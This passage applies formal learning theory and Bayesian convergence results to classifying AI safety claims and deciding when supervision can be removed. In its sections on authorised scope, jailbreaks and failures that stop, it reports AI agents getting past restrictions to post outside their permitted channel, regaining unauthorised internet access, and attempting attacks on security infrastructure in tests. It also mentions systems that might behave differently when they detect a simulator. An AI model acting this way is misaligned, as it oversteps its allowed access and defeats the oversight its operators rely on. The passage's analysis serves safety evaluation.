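Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, rejects the focus on infinite streams and interprets convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. In his framework, an agent doesn't distinguish between events that it could tell apart only with infinitely many observations. This removes much of the difficulty for someone who cares only about finite approximations to a hypothesis. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether incidents will ever stop, because finite data never settle that question. In later work,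 summarised in an LSE talk abstract, Huttegger uses a non-standard theory of probability in which agents expect convergence only for hypotheses that finite data can approximate. He thereby concedes part of Belot's point, since such agents no longer expect success on every question.

Huttegger also doubts that topology should constrain belief, because topology concerns closeness and limits, whereas probability concerns rational degrees of belief. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues develop this objection in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018). They argue that Belot's topological standard for modesty would itself require extreme opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. On every turn of the game, the second player can add incidents until they make up over 90 per cent of all runs, then clean runs until incidents make up under 10 per cent. So on a topologically typical stream,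 the incident rate never settles. Someone who treated topologically large sets as probable would have to be confident that frequencies have no limit.

This is a strong reason not to treat topological size as a measure of how likely failure is, but a weaker version of the objection remains. An evaluator might want to give her own failure a probability of one in a thousand without thinking it typical, and she still can't do so with a countably additive prior.

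Belot anticipated the suggestion that rational agents should avoid open-minded priors, and replied that a related problem affects every prior. Suppose an agent forecasts each day whether it will snow. She is calibrated if her average error approaches zero both on the days when she thinks snow is at least as likely as not and on the other days. Bayesian forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated. Yet Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* proves that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on a topologically large set of streams. In the game, the second player can use Putnam's strategy, making each day's weather the opposite of what the forecast favours. Cisewski and colleagues' doubts about topological size apply to this result too.

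Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the charge against agents with a single precise prior, but argues that it doesn't neatly extend to agents whose opinions are imprecise. We can represent an imprecise agent by a set of priors. Suppose the set contains the fair-coin prior and the mixed prior. Under the mixed prior, there is a 50 per cent chance that incidents will stop, in which case the fair-coin prior leads to the wrong answer. So this agent need not be certain that all her priors will converge to the truth. The example requires the two priors to disagree about which events have probability zero. If all the priors in a finite set agreed on that, each would imply that all of them were certain to converge to the truth.

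Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, rejects countable additivity and argues that without it, Bayesians can count even extreme humility as rational. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also defend modest priors that are only finitely additive. Gong and colleagues object that such priors can be deceptive, meaning the agent's posteriors can converge to certainty in a falsehood.

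Suppose, for example, that an evaluator is 50 per cent sure that exactly one incident will ever occur, but gives probability zero to its occurring on any particular run. Countable additivity would forbid this, because the probabilities for the particular runs add up to zero instead of 50 per cent. She puts her other 50 per cent on the fair coin. After ten clean runs, she is 99.9 per cent sure that there will be exactly one incident. When the first incident occurs, her probability for exactly one incident drops to zero and stays there, even if no other incident follows. By her own prior, she had a 50 per cent chance of becoming permanently certain of a falsehood.

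This Bayesian is humble, since she doesn't expect to succeed, but her prior is hard to recommend. Giving up countable additivity therefore answers the charge that Bayesians must be certain of success, but it also allows priors that prevent the people who hold them from achieving their aims.

However, it doesn't force an agent to be humble. Khan and colleagues prove that uncountably many priors are only finitely additive but still have posteriors that converge to the truth with probability one. They also correct a theorem about almost-uniform convergence that Michael Nielsen published in 2021. Convergence is almost uniform if, for any probability above zero, the posteriors approach the truth at a common rate outside some set of exceptions with a smaller probability.

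Nielsen claimed that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for this. Finite-data claims must approximate every hypothesis, as in step 1 of the proof above, and countable additivity must hold for the time at which a posterior first exceeds a threshold, as step 3 requires. Khan and colleagues construct a prior that meets both conditions and converges with probability one, but not almost uniformly. The conditions give a small set of exceptions for each margin r, but when countable additivity fails, combining these sets as in step 4 can produce a set with a large probability. It is still unknown whether the two conditions always ensure convergence with probability one.

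### Random streams

*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) proves that, for computable priors, the streams on which the posteriors converge to the truth, for suitable classes of computable quantities, are exactly the algorithmically random streams by standard definitions. A stream is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it passes every test in a certain class that a computer could carry out. For example, a stream that is random relative to the fair-coin prior must contain about as many 0s as 1s in the long run. For computable priors, this result answers the suspicion that a Bayesian is certain of success only because she has arbitrarily put every stream on which she would fail into a set of probability zero.

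The exceptions are therefore not arbitrary once the prior is given. But the result doesn't answer Kelly's criticism, because the prior still determines which streams count as random. Every stream on which incidents stop is non-random relative to the fair-coin prior, and an evaluator with that prior will be wrong if her system stops having incidents.

Zaffora Blando also uses randomness to show that Belot's problem is widespread. An agent with any computable prior that has full support is certain from the start that the stream is random in the sense Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966, and she remains certain after every finite record. She is therefore right on exactly the random streams, which have probability one but form a meagre set.

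### Whether updating ever costs reliability

An unsuitable prior can make a Bayesian unreliable even on an easy question, as the fair-coin prior does on the raven problem. If the ornithologist instead gives "all ravens are black" a 50 per cent chance and the fair-coin hypothesis the other 50 per cent, her posterior for "all ravens are black" approaches 1 on the all-black stream and drops to 0 at the first non-black raven. She then does as well as the bold ornithologist.

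John Earman conjectured in 1992 that if any method is reliable for a problem, some reliable method for it proceeds by Bayesian updating from a suitable prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems with only two possible kinds of observation, such as a green or a blue emerald, but the general case is still open. Juhl's result covers the incident records used here, but not an instrument whose readings can take three or more values.

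The conjecture concerns agents with unlimited powers of calculation. Updating can make computable agents less reliable, because it doesn't let them wait for more data before rejecting a hypothesis. The program that refutes Kelly and Schulte's hypothesis sometimes has to wait in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the AGM axioms, a standard account of belief revision without probabilities, don't allow waiting either, so replacing probabilities with plain beliefs doesn't by itself remove the problem.

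## Classifying concrete AI safety claims

To classify a claim about an AI system, an evaluator decides what her record will contain and replaces vague words with facts she can check. She then looks at how "every" and "some" occur in the reworded claim. We classify ten claims this way in the table, where the last column gives the strongest verdict a method can guarantee. We assume nothing about which records may occur, apart from the random sampling in the ninth row.

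| Claim | Data assumed | With vague words fixed | Class | Strongest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never acts outside its authorised scope | A log of every action | Every logged action is permitted by a written rule | Π₁ | Refuted, if false |
| Some prompt makes it misbehave | Responses to every prompt, tried in turn | Some response to some prompt breaks a checkable rule | Σ₁ | Verified, if true |
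| It lacks this dangerous capability | Results of every way of eliciting it, tried in turn | Every attempt fails | Π₁ | Refuted, if false |
| After the fix, failures will stop | A dated log of failures | After some run, every run is clean | Σ₂ | Verified in the limit, if true |
| Every shutdown request is eventually obeyed | A log of requests and shutdowns | For every request there is some later shutdown | Π₂ | Refuted in the limit, if false |
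| Every shutdown request is obeyed within 60 seconds | The same log, with a running clock | For every request there is a shutdown in the next 60 seconds | Π₁ | Refuted, if false |
| It passes this test suite | One run of each of 500 tests | Each of the 500 runs is a pass | Δ₁ | Decided |
| Every situation admits a safe action | Finished tests of every action in every situation | For every situation some action passes its test | Π₂ | Refuted in the limit, if false |
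| It fails on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks | Independent random samples of the tasks in use | The chance of failure is below 0.01 | Open in the weak topology | Statistically verified, if true |
| It would behave the same if nobody were watching | One response to each task | Every response matches one that nobody recorded | None | None, even in the limit |

Claims are classified by how evidence could verify or refute them, not by how likely they are. "It never acts outside its authorised scope" is refutable but not verifiable, whether "it" is a pocket calculator or an agent with a long history of violations. We can be far more confident in the claim about the calculator because we know how the calculator works.

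### Staying within authorised scope

Suppose a company logs every action of an AI agent, and a written rule determines at once whether each action is permitted. A single forbidden action in the log then refutes the claim that the agent never acts outside its authorised scope, but no finite number of permitted actions can verify it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a refuting action by an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI was evaluating it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, getting past restrictions that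 should have blocked its outside access. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used its idea.

The claim remains false of the model, however well the model behaves afterwards. After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it further and added safeguards. At most, OpenAI could then defend a new claim about the changed system, starting from the day it restored access.

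Neither of the model's two conflicting instructions permitted it to get past a block, so the fact that it obeyed the contest's instructions is weak grounds for saying the submission was authorised. Other cases are less clear. In one incident that OpenAI considers minor, the model connected to other machines belonging to the same user "without a good reason". Whether this was outside its scope depends on whether having access to a machine is enough to count as permission to connect to it.

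Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that we can't observe intentions directly and can easily reconstruct them after the event, when almost any harm can be called unintended. Similarly, if a developer can redraw the scope after each incident, no record will ever refute her claim. Großmann argues that people should judge a system by a target fixed in advance. For example, the developer could name a reviewer and count an action as out of scope exactly when he rules against it within 30 days. People might disagree with his rulings, but the claim would be refutable because the rulings would be in the record.

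The rule may also have to cover sequences of actions. OpenAI found that each step of a long task can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome of the whole sequence. The claim stays refutable if the rule forbids certain finite sequences. If the agent's scope also included a duty to report every change eventually, a log could not show a breach of that duty, because the report might still come.

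Even when the log contains a refutation, someone has to notice it. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more misaligned actions than before but still missed some, all of which OpenAI judged low severity.

### Finding a prompt that causes misbehaviour

Prompts are finite strings, so an evaluator can list them and test each one as often as she likes. If "misbehaves" means breaking a rule she can check, one bad response verifies the claim that some prompt makes the model misbehave, but an unsuccessful search never refutes it.

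OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests try to get around a model's refusals to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. If failing to refuse counts as misbehaviour, the requests that each model didn't refuse verify the claim that some prompt makes it misbehave. Astra's higher refusal rate matters for estimating the risk, but it doesn't make the claim any less true of Astra. OpenAI also surrounds the model with classifiers that can block harmful exchanges, so "Some prompt gets harmful help from the whole product" is a different claim. Verifying it would take a prompt that also gets past the classifiers.

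The claim can also be trivially true. If a model gives every possible next word a positive chance, then it gives every response, including forbidden ones, a positive chance on every prompt. Großmann cites a related result by Wolf and colleagues that, within their framework, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a positive probability.

A more useful claim is that some prompt makes the model misbehave in more than 1 per cent of runs. For a given prompt, the claim that it does so is open in the weak topology and so statistically verifiable. The claim that at least one prompt does so is also statistically verifiable, provided the evaluator divides her allowed chance of error among the prompts, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. If she instead tested 10,000 prompts with a 5 per cent chance of error each, she could expect up to 500 false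 positives.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability usually means that no method would elicit it, including better prompts, additional tools and further training, and not just that the model failed her tests. One success therefore refutes the claim, but no number of failures verifies it. We assume that evaluators would eventually try every method, since otherwise even the complete record of results might not settle the question.

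Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem", because researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do. Following Popper, Navaie concludes that safety claims are conjectures that must survive severe tests, and accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for general-purpose systems. This is good advice for claims that a system lacks a capability, which a test can refute. It doesn't help with the claim that failures will stop after a fix, because no test result could contradict it.

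OpenAI's statements about Astra in August and September 2026 show how a developer's position on a capability can change. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

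On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Taken literally, this would be true of any model, since failed tests never rule out a capability. Yet OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as having reached only the lower level, High. That required assuming that its evaluators could elicit capabilities well enough for their failures to be informative. The August statement is best read as meaning that, after Astra's strong results, OpenAI was no longer willing to infer from its tests that the capability was absent.

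On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release two days later, says Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access". That qualification fits the logical form of the claim, because a model has a capability if at least one way of eliciting it works.

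How conclusive this evidence is depends partly on what "many" means. If it means at least ten, success against ten systems would verify that part of the first condition. The examples in the September announcement are the browser, the operating system and two further unknown flaws that Astra used during a benchmark test. OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation, so outsiders have to trust that it had further evidence or extrapolate from these examples. The second condition doesn't include "many", but people could still disagree about which attacks are "novel" and which targets are "hardened".

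### Waiting for failures to stop

"After the fix, failures will stop" can mean that no failure will occur after the fix, which is refutable. It can also mean that failures will eventually stop, perhaps after several more, which is verifiable only in the limit. A developer who starts with the first reading and switches to the second after another failure has replaced a refutable claim with one that no finite record can refute.

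OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, after misconduct by its agents in early July 2026, the company made repairs and resumed its evaluations, but by 8 July the agents had regained unauthorized internet access. This refutes the first reading for that repair but not the second, because the failures might still have stopped later.

A clean record is inconclusive too. In its July report on the long-running model, OpenAI said it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This is consistent with both readings, and also with the claim that serious circumventions will recur forever. The record is also harder to interpret because OpenAI itself judges which incidents are serious.

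An evaluator can verify the second reading in the limit by the method for "only finitely many incidents will occur". The method's guarantee assumes that the system runs forever. If the owner retires the system after 10,000 runs, its failures will stop whether or not the fix worked. Operators usually want to know whether failures will stop soon enough. They can ask instead whether any failure will occur between run 500 and run 10,000, which is decidable, or whether at most two more failures will occur, which is refutable. A third failure would refute the latter claim, but the fix might still work eventually. Any of these claims could be true without the fix being the reason the failures stopped. Whether it was the reason depends on what would have happened without it, which can't be read from the log.

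### Obeying a shutdown request

Suppose operators restart a system after every shutdown, so they can make unlimited requests. One shutdown counts as obeying all the requests made since the last restart. "Every shutdown request is eventually obeyed" then means that for every request there is a later shutdown.

Researchers in runtime verification, who build monitors (programs that check other programs as they run), often use an example of the same form, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that no monitor can settle this claim, because however long it has run, every request may still be granted or a later one may go unanswered. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) therefore classes every finite record as inconclusive.

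The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use a more lenient standard, under which a claim is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that would settle it. "Exactly two incidents will occur" meets this standard, because enough further incidents would refute it. "Every shutdown request is eventually obeyed" doesn't, because after any continuation a later request could still be ignored and a pending one could still be obeyed.

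An evaluator can still refute the shutdown claim in the limit by saying "false" while a request is pending and "true" otherwise. If the system ignores a request forever, she settles on "false". No method can verify the claim in the limit, for the same reason that no method can settle on "incidents recur forever" if and only if they do.

**Adding a deadline.** "Every shutdown request is obeyed within 60 seconds" is refutable, because one request still pending after 61 seconds contradicts it. Engineers add deadlines for this reason. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) considers a robot that should go to its charging station when its battery is low. Without a deadline, only an infinitely long run could violate this requirement, so the paper specifies a delay within which the robot must start moving.

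A deadline helps only if the record shows time passing. If the system writes its own log and freezes after a request, the log may never show that 60 seconds have gone by. For monitoring, Amara and colleagues assume that time never stops advancing in this way. In practice, operators could keep the clock on a separate machine.

The deadline also makes the claim stricter. A system that always takes 61 seconds to stop violates it, even though it obeys every request. Meeting the deadline may still not prevent harm, since an agent that takes ten actions a second can take 600 in a minute. To limit harm, an operator should therefore choose the deadline based on how much the system could do before it stops, even if a longer deadline would be easier to meet.

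If she raises the deadline each time the system misses it, she is testing the claim that there is some deadline it always meets. As with a search limit that keeps rising, this claim is Σ₂ and no longer refutable. It is still stronger than the claim that the system eventually obeys every request. A system that takes one second to obey the first request, two for the second, four for the third and so on obeys every request but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

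Replacing the deadline with a long-run average also makes the claim irrefutable. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, show that finite observations can refute any false upper limit on the longest response time, but cannot refute one on the long-run average. However slow the responses have been so far, later ones can still bring the average down.

### What it costs to change the class

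**A finite set of inputs.** Suppose the operators make exactly ten shutdown requests and set no deadline. The claim "the system eventually obeys all ten" is verifiable, since ten shutdowns would establish it, but not refutable, since the system might still obey a pending request. With a deadline, the claim is decidable. A fixed suite of 500 tests also gives a definite answer, but only about those tests. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of misbehaviour of a kind that its existing evaluations had not captured.

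The same limitation applies to a test in which OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The results establish that Astra made no attempt in these tests, but not whether it ever would in real use. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, "not normal production use".

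**A proof about the code.** No amount of observation could verify that a program always shuts down within 60 seconds of receiving a signal, but a developer might prove it from the program's code. She needs a proof only for her own program, not a procedure that works for every program. The proof covers the version she checked and assumes that the signal arrives and the hardware works. It doesn't cover a copy of the program running somewhere else.

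Großmann makes a similar point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove quantitative safety guarantees using a formal model of the world. The guarantees depend on that model and on the chosen definition of safety, and an accurate model is hard to get for an open, changing environment.

A proof can be correct even though its conditions rarely hold where people need it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for software built around language models. One guarantee concerns how sensitive a text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) is to edits. Its condition held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs in the paper's tests, but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries.

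**A tolerated failure rate.** If a developer claims only that her system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests, she can verify this with a 5 per cent chance of error by testing about 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finding no failures. Commercial aviation has a far stricter target for catastrophic failures, fewer than one per billion flight-hours. To verify such a rate by testing alone, she would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 copies running for a year without one. Navaie uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack the records of past failures and the stable conditions that would give such a number a clear meaning.

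A system with a verified failure rate may still fail often because, as Großmann points out, even a very small rate can lead to many failures when people use a system millions of times. At one failure per million requests, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. The rate also applies only to requests like those in the sample. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, and an attacker who finds one that reliably makes the system fail can send it as often as they like.

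## Acting on a verdict that may still change

Suppose a company must decide this week whether to let a system run without supervision. The company's evaluator has recorded 1,000 clean runs and, following the bold ornithologist's method, concludes that no incident will ever occur. She can prove that this method eventually settles on the right answer, but not that it has already done so. John Maynard Keynes's remark about economics that "in the long run we are all dead" also applies to her situation. *Let Us Eat and Drink, for Tomorrow We Die* (Lunn, 2017) examines the source of that remark.

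The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that convergence is compatible with any behavior in the short run. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) reports that he concluded we need further norms of rational inference besides a guarantee of convergence. If the company will retire the system after 10,000 runs, a reliable method could give any verdicts up to then, as it could for the ornithologist's first thousand black ravens. Two evaluators with reliable methods could therefore contradict each other every time the company has to make a decision.

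### Why there is no stopping time

A stopping rule determines, from the evaluator's data alone, when she should treat her current verdict as final. Suppose the rule eventually takes effect on every stream in K, and the verdict is always correct when it does. That verdict is then correct for every stream in K that shares her record at that point, so the record settles the question. Only decidable claims therefore have such a rule. For any other claim, every stopping rule fails on some stream in K, either by never taking effect or by making a wrong verdict final.

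A deadline, meaning a number of runs fixed in advance, is even harder to get. For "no incident will ever occur", no number n works, because a stream with no incidents and a stream whose first incident comes at run n + 1 look the same after n runs. A more cautious method doesn't avoid this. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, calls the result "mathematically inescapable".

A decidable claim may have no deadline, meaning no fixed number of runs by which it must be settled. For example, an evaluator may know that an incident will occur and ask whether the first one will fall on an even-numbered run. The first incident will settle the question, but she can't say how long she will have to wait. But when any sequence of incidents and clean runs is possible, every decidable claim has a deadline. If a claim had none, there would be records of every length that left the question open.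 We could then build an infinite stream one run at a time, always choosing a result that still has arbitrarily long extensions that leave the question open. The claim would never be settled on that stream, so it would not be decidable.

### Guarantees that come with a number

Computer scientists who study PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning obtain deadlines by allowing the learner a small probability of failure and requiring her conclusion to be only approximately right.

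Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting, from the description of a task, whether the system will fail on it. She knows that one of them is always right. She tests the system on m randomly chosen tasks and adopts any rule that predicted every result. A rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of tasks has a chance below 0.95^m of surviving. The chance that at least one such rule survives is therefore below

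1,000 × 0.95^m,

which is less than 1 per cent when m = 225. After 225 tasks, she has at least a 99 per cent chance of having adopted a rule that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of tasks. This number is the same whichever rule is correct and however common each kind of task is.

With a million candidate rules she would need 360 tasks. With infinitely many, this calculation doesn't work, although a similar guarantee can still be had if the set of rules has finite VC dimension. The guarantee also requires that the tasks she tests and the tasks she later cares about come from the same distribution. Even then, her rule may be wrong on 5 per cent of tasks, and those could include all the dangerous ones.

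If a Bayesian's posteriors converge almost uniformly, in the sense that Nielsen studied, she can use her prior to calculate a date from which they will stay close to the truth, except on a set of data streams to which she gives a small probability. Suppose an evaluator is 50 per cent sure that no incident will ever occur, and otherwise expects each run to have an independent 50 per cent chance of one. Before the first run, she can be over 99 per cent sure that from run 7 onwards her probability for "no incident" will be within one percentage point of the truth. If she instead expected a faulty system to have a one-in-a-million chance of an incident per run, the date would move to about run 4.6 million. The date is therefore only as reliable as her opinion about how often a faulty system fails.

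### Replies to the objection

One reply, associated with Kelly, is that convergence is a minimum requirement, and some methods fail it. An evaluator with the fair-coin prior would never recognise that incidents had stopped, however much data she saw, so she would recommend paying for supervision for ever. Similarly, Lin reports that statisticians generally regard consistency, a guarantee that a large enough sample will probably bring an estimate close to the truth, as a "minimum qualification" for a method.

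But the requirement matters less to someone with a fixed horizon. A method that is right for the first 10,000 runs and wrong ever after would suit the company perfectly, even though it fails the requirement. The company may have no use for a method that meets the requirement but settles on the truth only at run 20,000.

**Reichenbach's vindication.** Reichenbach tried to show that we have nothing to lose by using induction. An evaluator who follows his rule and has seen m incidents in n runs posits that the long-run frequency is close to m/n, then corrects this as more runs come in. Her posits approach the frequency's limit if it has one, and no rule can find a limit that doesn't exist. So his rule succeeds if any rule does, and the argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform.

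The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* explains that infinitely many other rules share this property. An evaluator could, for example, posit (m + 1,000)/(n + 1,000). After 1,000 clean runs, Reichenbach's rule gives an incident rate of zero and hers gives 50 per cent, although both approach the same limit. Salmon (1957) held in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* that justifying induction meant justifying a choice among the many possible rules, which Reichenbach's argument doesn't do. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was the simplest. Salmon answered that simplicity could decide only between equivalent rules, and these aren't equivalent because they don't converge uniformly, so some of them still disagree widely however many runs the evaluator has seen.

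Salmon tried to exclude the rivals by further requiring that the posited frequencies not be negative, that they add up to one, and that they not depend on the language in which the evaluator describes her evidence. The last condition counts against the rule (m + 1)/(n + 2), which gives an incident rate of 1/12 after ten clean runs. If she also distinguishes clean runs by day from clean runs by night, the corresponding rule for three categories gives 1/13.

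Hacking raised difficulties for this rescue in *Salmon's Vindication*. He later showed that singling out Reichenbach's rule also requires a symmetry condition, under which the order of the observations makes no difference. Suppose an evaluator posits the frequency in the most recent half of the runs. Her posits also approach the limit, and they don't depend on her vocabulary. After 500 runs with 50 incidents and then 500 clean runs, Reichenbach's rule gives 5 per cent and hers gives zero. If someone repaired the system at run 500, hers is the better estimate. To exclude her rule, we have to assume that order carries no information, which is the sort of factual assumption Reichenbach wanted to avoid. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, proposed adopting such an assumption as a wager and testing it later, but this doesn't help someone who has to decide before the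 test.

The claim that we have nothing to lose is also doubtful once someone acts on a posit. If the frequency never settles, a company that relied on the posit may suffer many more incidents than one that refused to run the system.

Schulte answers Salmon by adding aims of the same kind, such as reaching the truth quickly and with few reversals. He compares methods by dominance. One method dominates another for speed if it never reaches the truth later and sometimes reaches it earlier. Suppose one evaluator concludes after the first clean run that no incident will ever occur, while another waits for 100 clean runs. The second is slower if every run is clean, and no faster on any other stream. Speed alone doesn't rule out an evaluator who starts by predicting an incident, because he is right sooner if one occurs, but he may need an extra reversal. Together, the two aims leave only the method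 of concluding after the first clean run that no incident will ever occur, and reversing only if one does.

This constrains the short run, but it isn't enough for a decision. The bold evaluator gives the same verdict after one clean run as after a million, although a sensible company would remove supervision more readily in the second case. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* has the same difficulty. On its account, an agent has inductive reason to believe a claim if, after affirming it on true evidence, she could decide it in the limit with as few mind changes as possible and no more than she tolerates. An agent who tolerates one mind change would then seem to have such a reason after a single clean run. This is defensible as an account of what to conjecture, but it doesn't determine how much she should risk on the conjecture.

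Lin proposes that the best methods for a problem must at least achieve the strongest mode of convergence the problem allows. If uniform convergence is possible, they must achieve it. The raven problem doesn't allow uniform convergence, but a method can converge and also be stable, which means it never abandons the truth once it has it. Requiring stability rules out concluding "not all ravens are black" from black ravens alone, as does the aim of avoiding harmful reversals.

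Lin also applies this proposal to the "hard raven problem", where a white raven may stay hidden for ever and no method can succeed in every possibility. He asks whether a method can at least succeed almost everywhere, meaning that among the possibilities in which each hypothesis is true, it fails only on a nowhere dense set.

Generalising from observed black ravens to all ravens fails only if white ravens exist but are never observed. Those possibilities form a nowhere dense set among the possibilities in which some raven isn't black, because any finite record can continue with a white raven, which rules them all out. Concluding instead that an unobserved white raven exists fails in every possibility in which all ravens are black. Lin proves that only methods that generalise achieve the best available combination of properties: they succeed almost everywhere, they are stable, and no other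 method succeeds in all the same possibilities and more.

The evaluator's equivalent of a hidden white raven is an incident that never reaches her log. Lin's standard would lead her to conclude from a clean log that no incidents occur. But a nowhere dense set of possibilities isn't necessarily improbable, and an unlogged incident may be what the company fears most. Lin accepts that inquirers may have ideals besides convergence. An evaluator who thinks missing an incident is much worse than raising a false alarm has a good reason to withhold the conclusion.

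### What the company can do this week

The evaluator can narrow the claim to one with a deadline, such as "no incident in the next 10,000 runs". The company will then have an answer by the end of those runs, which helps if it can postpone its decision or review it later. If the system always responds to the same task in the same way, the company could instead use it only for tasks it has already passed. The company would then have its answer now, but the system would be less useful.

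She can also add an assumption, such as that any fault appears within the first 1,000 runs. The clean record can't support this assumption, so she has to defend it with other evidence. Suppose that in 40 earlier versions of the system, every known fault appeared by run 600. This gives the assumption some support, but if the company retired most of those versions after 2,000 runs, their records would not include a fault that would have first appeared at run 5,000.

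If the company can accept some incidents, a stated error rate may be enough. Suppose she planned a test of 1,000 independent runs and all were clean. A system with an incident rate of 0.3 per cent or more would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. If each unsupervised run saves £1 and an incident costs £100, incidents at a rate of 0.3 per cent cost an average of 30 pence per run, so removing supervision is worthwhile. If an incident costs £1,000, the average rises to £3 per run, and she would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound from 0.3 per cent to the break-even rate of 0.1 per cent.

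Finally, the company can act on the evaluator's verdict provisionally, removing supervision now and restoring it after the first incident. The verdict may be wrong for any number of runs, but the mistake does no damage until that incident, and at most one incident occurs without supervision. The company must be able to notice the incident and restore supervision afterwards, which it can't do if the incident also destroys the log or the controls.

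Claims that are verifiable only in the limit offer no such protection. If the company removes supervision whenever the evaluator says that incidents have stopped, she may be wrong any number of times, and each mistake can lead to another incident. The company could supervise the system permanently after the third mistake. This limits the damage, but if incidents stop after that, the company will never recognise it, so its policy no longer converges to the right answer in every case. It is still the better policy for a company that can't tolerate a fourth mistake.

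### When the refuting observation is the harm

A provisional policy is acceptable only if the company can tolerate the first incident. Suppose the system controls a chemical plant, and an incident is a fatal release of gas. The claim "No fatal release will ever occur" is refutable, and the evaluator will drop it as soon as a release occurs. Her method is reliable, but she corrects her verdict only after people have died. The same problem arises for the claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability, if the first evidence against it is a real attack.

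Testing the plant by running it can cause the harm that the test is meant to rule out. Suppose the company would accept a rate just below one release per million runs. About three million runs without a release would support the claim that the rate is below one in a million, with a 5 per cent chance of error. But if the true rate were one in a million, the test would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one release.

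With staged release, the company starts with a small plant or a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. This works only if an early incident does less harm than a later one, its effects appear before the next stage begins, and the company can still withdraw. It also works better for common faults than for rare ones. If a fault causes an incident in one run in 100,000, a first stage of 1,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while a later stage of 100,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance. Some faults exist only at full scale, for instance when many copies of a system compete for the same resource. Staged release is also unsuitable if even one incident would be intolerable, because the smallest first stage could cause one.

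A simulator lets the refuting observation occur without harm. The evaluator doesn't need a perfect simulator, since false alarms waste only time and money, but it must reproduce every disaster that could happen in the real plant. The clearest refutation of this assumption would be a real disaster that the simulator missed. She can test it indirectly by checking whether the simulator predicts harmless events in the real plant, such as small rises in pressure, but she then has to assume that if it gets small deviations right, it also gets large ones right. If the system can detect that it is in a simulator, its behaviour there may not carry over to the plant at all.

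Engineers might prove from the control program's code, without running it, that it never opens a certain valve while the measured pressure is above a limit. The plant is then safe from this kind of release if the sensor is accurate and the valve does what the program tells it to. These are empirical claims too, but engineers can test a sensor and a valve on a workbench. The proof therefore replaces a claim that only a disaster could refute with others that they can test safely. They must still assume that they have thought of every route by which gas could escape. If gas can leak through a pipe that nobody included in the model, the plant is unsafe even though the theorem is true.

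The company can combine these approaches, for example by proving that an emergency shut-off works and then relying on it during a staged release. If it can't defend the assumptions behind any of them, it can keep the supervision or not run the plant. Either choice has a cost, but the company can usually estimate it in advance.
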